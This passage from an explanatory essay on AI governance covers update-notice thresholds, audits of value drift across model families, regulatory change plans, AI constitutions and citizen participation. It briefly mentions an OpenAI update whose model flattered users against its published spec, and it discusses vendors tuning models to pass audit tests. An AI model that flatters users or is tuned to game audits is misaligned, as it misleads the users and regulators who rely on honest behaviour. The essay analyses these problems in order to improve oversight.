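Telling users about every update would not help, because they would stop reading the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that the developer measure the system on a fixed list of qualities, such as accuracy and stability across groups of patients. Call the results *m*₀ at deployment and *m*ᵢ after update *i*. The developer must tell users about the update if

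Δ(*m*₀, *m*ᵢ) > ε,

where Δ is the distance between the two sets of results and ε is a threshold fixed for that setting. Doctors would then see a short banner on the screen they already use, auditors would get a full record, and someone at the hospital would acknowledge the notice.

The acknowledgement would help establish who knew what, but it could also shift blame unfairly. A doctor who taps "OK" on a banner during a night shift still has eight months of habit and has not yet learned when the new version errs. Ferrario and Hatherley leave it to future work to test whether such notices change how people use a system. The hospital could meanwhile let doctors practise on cases where the old and new versions disagree.

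### Have models' priorities shifted?

There is some evidence that the priorities of leading models have moved in a common direction. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (September 2026), Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues compared versions of six model families: Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, Grok and DeepSeek. They wrote ten scenarios, each setting two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) against each other. In one, a user with little savings wants help writing a letter of immediate resignation after a bad day at work. The model can write the letter as asked, which counts as favoring autonomy, or first talk through savings and health insurance, which counts as favoring helpfulness.

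Each of 27 models was given every scenario in 21 wordings, with the two options in both orders, for a total of 420 trials. A choice counted only if the model made it in both orders, so a habit of picking the first option could not affect the result. Each value's weight is the share of choices that favoured it, and the five weights sum to one.

From the oldest version to the newest, the weight on autonomy fell in five of the six families (all but Grok), the weight on equity rose in five, and the weight on safety rose in four. The average fall in autonomy was 0.042, which is not large. Comparing only the first and last versions in each family can't rule out chance (p = 0.375). The evidence for a real trend comes from the versions in between, which mostly moved in the same direction. If the order of versions did not matter, a pattern this strong would appear only about 1.3% of the time.

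Most of the fall came in low-stakes scenarios, where the oldest GPT model chose autonomy in 7 of 30 trials and the newest in none of 42. Mitic and colleagues infer that better safety training does not explain the change. That may be right, but the low-stakes group contains only two scenarios, the resignation letter and one about satire. In the resignation scenario, the model that talks about savings still writes whatever letter the user decides on, which many people would call good service. The weights also must sum to one, so a model that gives more weight to equity must give less to something else. And the trials record which option a model picks when someone describes both, which may differ from how it treats a real user.

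The study cannot show whether any company intended the shift. But an audit using its method costs between $0.42 and $2.10 per model, so a regulator could run one on every release and ask the developer to explain any large shift.

### Approval in advance, and approval again

Regulators of medical devices faced this problem early, because a device that learns from new data may change after they approve it. The US Food and Drug Administration now lets a manufacturer submit a change plan with the device. The plan lists the updates the manufacturer expects to make, the tests each must pass, and the risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that follows it without applying again. The plan for the stroke system might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the system still catches at least 90% of major blockages, both overall and in patients over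 75. The manufacturer therefore commits to a test before it knows the result. But if nobody thought to set a separate threshold for patients over 75, an update that works less well for them can still pass.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that alters the system's intended purpose, or one that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act. Changes to a learning system do not count if the provider specified and documented them in advance. An operator that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties, which should discourage agencies from casually adapting a vendor's product.

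For most standalone high-risk systems, including benefits tools, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it also judges whether its own update is substantial. The test is also coarse. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many updates stay within the approved limits but still change how people should read the system's outputs. After an update, a benefits tool could refuse noticeably more people and still meet every requirement on accuracy, logging and human oversight.

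Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that American agencies follow a public procedure when they make a material change to a model. An agency that amends a regulation usually has to publish the proposal and consider public comments. If it updates a model and then refuses people it used to approve, the effect may be the same, but it has not amended a regulation. Under Caputo's proposal, agencies would judge whether a change is material by its effect on outcomes, the factors that drive decisions, particular groups and the system's basic design. For a material change, the agency would have to give notice, explain the expected effect and update a public file on the model. Minor updates would only go into a change log, because a full procedure for each one would prevent the technology from developing. If an update in effect alters the standard that claimants must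 meet, the agency would have to follow the ordinary procedure for amending a rule.

The legal difficulty is a 2015 Supreme Court decision that bars courts from requiring more procedure than the Administrative Procedure Act does. Caputo answers that updating an AI system that applies a rule in effect amends the rule, so the Act already covers the update. An agency would reply that the new version applies the old rule more accurately. That will sometimes be true, but a court would need evidence of what the update did to decide.

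### A threshold on 10,000 cases

An agency could produce that evidence by keeping a fixed set of 10,000 past benefit cases and running every new version on them before release. If the current version approves 6,200 cases and the new one approves 5,900, the approval rate has fallen three percentage points, from 62% to 59%. An agency with a two-point threshold would then have to give notice, even though no one had rewritten a rule.

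Both versions decide the same cases, so a change in who applies cannot explain the difference. The 300 people may never have been eligible, in which case the notice lets the agency say so and lets claimants' lawyers check.

The overall approval rate can miss large changes. If the new version refused 400 people whom the old one approved, and approved 400 whom the old one refused, the rate would stay at 62% while 800 people got a different answer. Or suppose 1,000 of the cases come from people who applied in a second language, and approvals among them fall from 600 to 450. Their approval rate drops by 15 percentage points, but the overall rate drops by only 1.5, which is below the threshold. The agency should therefore also count changed decisions and set thresholds for particular groups.

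A vendor that wants to avoid notice can divide one large change into several small ones.

| Version | Cases approved | Change from previous version | Change from approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved version | 6,200 | – | – |
| First update | 6,050 | −1.5 points | −1.5 points |
| Second update | 5,900 | −1.5 points | −3.0 points |
| Third update | 5,750 | −1.5 points | −4.5 points |

No update changes the approval rate by two points compared with the previous version. Ferrario and Hatherley's rule compares each update with the version at deployment, so the second update would require notice. After that, almost every later update would also require notice, even one that changed nothing. The agency can avoid this by adopting the new version as its baseline once it has given notice and answered objections. The approval rate could still drift downwards, but the agency would have to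 notify the public each time it had moved two points from the current baseline.

The vendor could tune the new version to pass, as it could with an insurer's test calls, so an outside auditor should hold the 10,000 cases and replace some of them regularly. The approved version has to stay available so it can be run on the new cases. The test also has to cover the whole system, including its instructions and data feeds, because a test of the model alone would not have caught the change to Grok.

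A notice threshold delays urgent fixes as well as harmful changes. Suppose the agency decides 1 million claims a year and discovers a fault that wrongly refuses 4% of them. Fixing the fault would raise the approval rate by four points, so it would also require notice. If the agency has to wait 30 days, it will wrongly refuse about 3,300 more families. It could exempt changes that help claimants, but a family that is wrongly approved may later have to repay the money.

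A better rule would let the agency make an emergency change at once, provided it publishes the reason the same day and holds the review afterwards. Returning to a version that has already passed review should need no notice. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have withdrawn the update that made its model flatter users just as quickly as it did.

Emergency changes could become routine. American agencies can skip advance notice of a regulation when they have good cause. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that they had issued about 35% of major rules without first proposing them for public comment, often on this ground, and had not always answered the comments they invited afterwards. If an agency misses the deadline for reviewing an emergency change to a model, it could be barred from releasing non-urgent updates until it finishes the review. This would be safer than letting the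 change lapse automatically, which would bring back any fault the change had repaired.

### When the public's values move

All these procedures treat the approved version as the standard and any departure from it as a possible problem, but over a long enough period the approved version may itself become a problem. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, argued in *Design for Value Change* that engineers should expect values to change while the things they build are still in use. He distinguished five kinds of change, illustrated here with invented examples from a benefits system.

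| What changes | Example in a benefits system |
|---|---|
| A new value emerges | People come to expect an explanation from a machine |
| An existing value becomes relevant | Energy use begins to matter in the choice of software |
| Priorities shift | Paying quickly comes to matter more than catching every error |
| The meaning of a value shifts | "Family" comes to include unmarried couples |
| The detailed requirement shifts | The law lowers the acceptable gap in error rates between groups |

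Van de Poel suggested three qualities that help a design cope with changing values. An adaptable system is one that engineers can alter, for example because the definition of a family sits in one table rather than throughout the code. A flexible system lets staff use it differently without altering it, perhaps by sending more cases to a caseworker. A robust system keeps working acceptably under several sets of values. Adaptability and flexibility also have a drawback, because the next minister can easily tamper with a definition that is easy to correct.

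A model trained on past decisions is harder to change than a table. If caseworkers spent twenty years treating unmarried couples with suspicion, the model may have learned to do the same from thousands of small clues, and changing the official definition will not undo that. The agency's 10,000 test cases would have the same bias, so a corrected model's results would differ from many of the old decisions, and the test would flag the correction as a large and suspicious change.

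At the extreme, values could become nearly permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) calls a feature of the future locked in once its range of plausible outcomes has become much smaller. It argues that AI able to do everything people can do would make it feasible to preserve detailed values for millions of years. An institution run by such systems could store its goals in many places with error correction. It could restart a copy of the original system to judge doubtful cases, or take a majority vote among copies with different experiences. No current system comes close to doing this, and the paper argues that it would be possible, not that it is likely. The longest-lasting versions also assume an institution strong enough to defeat any challenger.

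To guard against a careless vendor, an agency would keep the original version of the system, compare every successor with it and treat divergence as a warning. This is sensible for a few years, but an agency that did it for thirty would be enforcing the values of whoever chose the first baseline.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

One remedy is to have permission to use a system expire unless someone renews it. *The urban right to AI* recommends that cities treat AI systems as they treat streets, which they commission, evaluate and periodically recommission. Those who want to keep the existing priorities must then make the case for them, a burden that ordinarily falls on those who want change.

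Experience with expiry dates in government is mixed. In 1976 Colorado passed a law under which state agencies close unless the legislature renews them, and most other states adopted similar laws. Several later dropped or suspended the reviews, which took a lot of work and closed few agencies. An expiry date on a benefits system would probably be even less credible, because the legislature would renew the system to keep families paid, whatever the review found.

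The threat of expiry is more believable if it applies to a narrower permission. A legislature could allow the tool to refuse claims without a caseworker for three years at a time. If nobody renewed the permission, the tool would go on approving claims and staff would take over the refusals, so the agency would have a reason to keep enough trained staff as a fallback. The renewal review should include new test cases, decided by people who apply current values and have not seen the old answers.

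### Constitutions with an amendment procedure

Reviewers need a statement of what the system is supposed to pursue, and some developers publish one for their models. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Each company decides for itself when to revise its document. The D.C. Circuit's view of training as a security risk gives the companies a reason to publish less.

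Publishing a constitution helps outsiders hold a company to its word, but the model may not behave as the text says it should. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited flattering users when the company released its April 2025 update. The updated model flattered them anyway, though no one had amended the document. A published constitution is therefore of limited use without tests that compare the model's behaviour with it.

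Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose a procedure for national models, with Denmark as their example. Citizens would propose provisions and challenge existing ones, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide. Each provision would be labelled settled, underdetermined or contested. A settled provision has general agreement. An underdetermined one deliberately leaves a question open until someone knows where the model will run, for instance because countries' laws conflict. For a contested provision, the constitution includes the minority's wording beside the majority's. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, belongs to a group in society, not just a few individuals, and concerns values, not facts.

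The committee would review contested provisions at fixed intervals and could adopt the minority's wording. Recording the losing side lets an auditor see whether the same group loses in every revision. Labeling a provision as contested is less helpful for a system that has to decide. A chatbot can describe both views of a contested question, but a benefits tool must pay a claim or refuse it. For high-stakes public decisions, Beltoft and colleagues suggest that the model should often hand the case to a person.

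They tested the procedure in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers and half citizens drawn by lot. Some citizens acted in bad faith. A run succeeded if at least 90% of the provisions in the constitution were harmless. When the bad actors proposed harmful provisions, at least 95% of runs succeeded as long as they made up no more than 55% of the citizens. When they instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, the limit was 80%, but the queue grew so long that many good proposals never got through. Even with no bad actors, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end of a run.

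The result depends heavily on the assumption that every developer on the committee acts in good faith. When at least three-quarters of the citizens were corrupt, the typical constitution was entirely harmful if developers held a quarter of the seats and entirely harmless if they held three-quarters. If the developers acted in bad faith instead, giving them three-quarters of the seats would presumably make the constitution harmful. The simulation is therefore better evidence about queues and floods of false claims than about whom to trust. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that giving developers more seats leaves citizens with less power.

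### Does easy amendment ease capture?

A high bar for amendment also causes problems. Suppose a committee of 50 citizens, drawn by lot each year, controls the constitution of a benefits system. An organised faction makes up 40% of the population and always votes together, and everyone else votes against it. The table gives the faction's chances under three voting rules.

| What an amendment needs | Faction passes a change at least once in ten years | Faction can block a given change that everyone else wants |
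|---|---|---|
| A majority of one committee | About 45% | About 10% |
| Two-thirds of one committee | Below 0.1% | About 84% |
| A majority of two committees in a row | About 3% | About 19% |

With a simple majority, the faction needs only one lucky draw to win. A two-thirds rule almost eliminates that risk, but it lets the faction block nearly any change, including the repeal of something it pushed through before the rule existed. Requiring two votes a year apart handles both problems reasonably well. This delays changes by a year, so urgent ones again need a separate route. The calculation leaves out the campaigning and bargaining that real factions also do.

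### Who takes part, and who decides?

A lottery represents the population as a whole, but a benefits system affects some people far more than others. People who claim disability benefits might fill three of the 50 seats. Reserving seats for them would bring in knowledge that the other members lack. But someone would have to decide which groups deserve seats before any vote takes place.

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people have a "Right to AI", a right to help govern the systems that shape their lives. They distinguish four levels of public control. At the first, people are customers who may fill in a survey. At the second, a company consults them but makes the decision itself. At the third, government sets the rules. At the fourth, citizens control the system through bodies such as assemblies and data trusts.

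Developers' consultations have so far reached the second level. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model, and trained an experimental model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world and made some changes to it. In both cases the company chose the questions and could ignore the answers. Such consultation can still expose disagreements that staff had not noticed, but it is misleading when a company presents it as consent, which critics call participation washing.

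Of the nine projects Mushkani and colleagues review, WeBuildAI is the most relevant to coordination infrastructure. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff designed the rule that matched donations to recipients. On past data, their rule sent more donations to organisations in poorer areas with less access to food than human allocators had. This result is encouraging, but a test on past data can't show how the rule would work once people adapted to it. In another project, speakers of African languages built translation data together, and outsiders later repackaged some of the work for profit.

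Participation may also produce no clear instruction. *The urban right to AI* describes a workshop in which residents of Montréal compared street images from a model tuned to local preferences with images from the original model. They preferred the tuned model in 700 comparisons and the original in 300, and were neutral in the other 1,100, so more than half of the judgements gave the designers no direction. Someone still has to decide those cases, and should disclose that the public expressed no preference.

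Supporters of a market-led approach would leave all this to customers, who can switch if they dislike a model's values, so no single set of values has to be chosen for everyone. Mitic and colleagues offer some support for variety among models. They gave the same ten scenarios to 1,649 Americans and to AI models. Autonomy carried the most weight for 19% of the Americans, but for none of the 23 models with sufficiently consistent answers. In their calculations, two hypothetical models, one devoted to honesty and the other to autonomy, would suit people better on average than all 23.

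A benefits agency can't let each claimant pick the model that assesses her claim, and a bank's customers can't choose its fraud software. Such systems have to apply one set of priorities to everyone. Some would therefore leave the choice of priorities to the state, and they add that citizens' bodies may lack expertise and reflect local prejudice. Mushkani and colleagues reply that local participation can supplement national rules, and that specialists can settle technical details while the public sets the aims.

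Elected officials should probably keep the final say over a public benefits system, because they can change the law and voters can remove them. A citizens' committee could have the power to force a public vote in the legislature when it finds that the system no longer reflects what people want. That would prevent officials from leaving old priorities in place by doing nothing. No electorate matches the people affected by a general-purpose model used in a hundred countries. The developer will keep deciding what the model pursues unless governments intervene, and one government's demands may conflict with another's. Operators can reduce the effect of changes to the model on their own services if they can keep an approved version running while they test the next one and decide whether to accept it.
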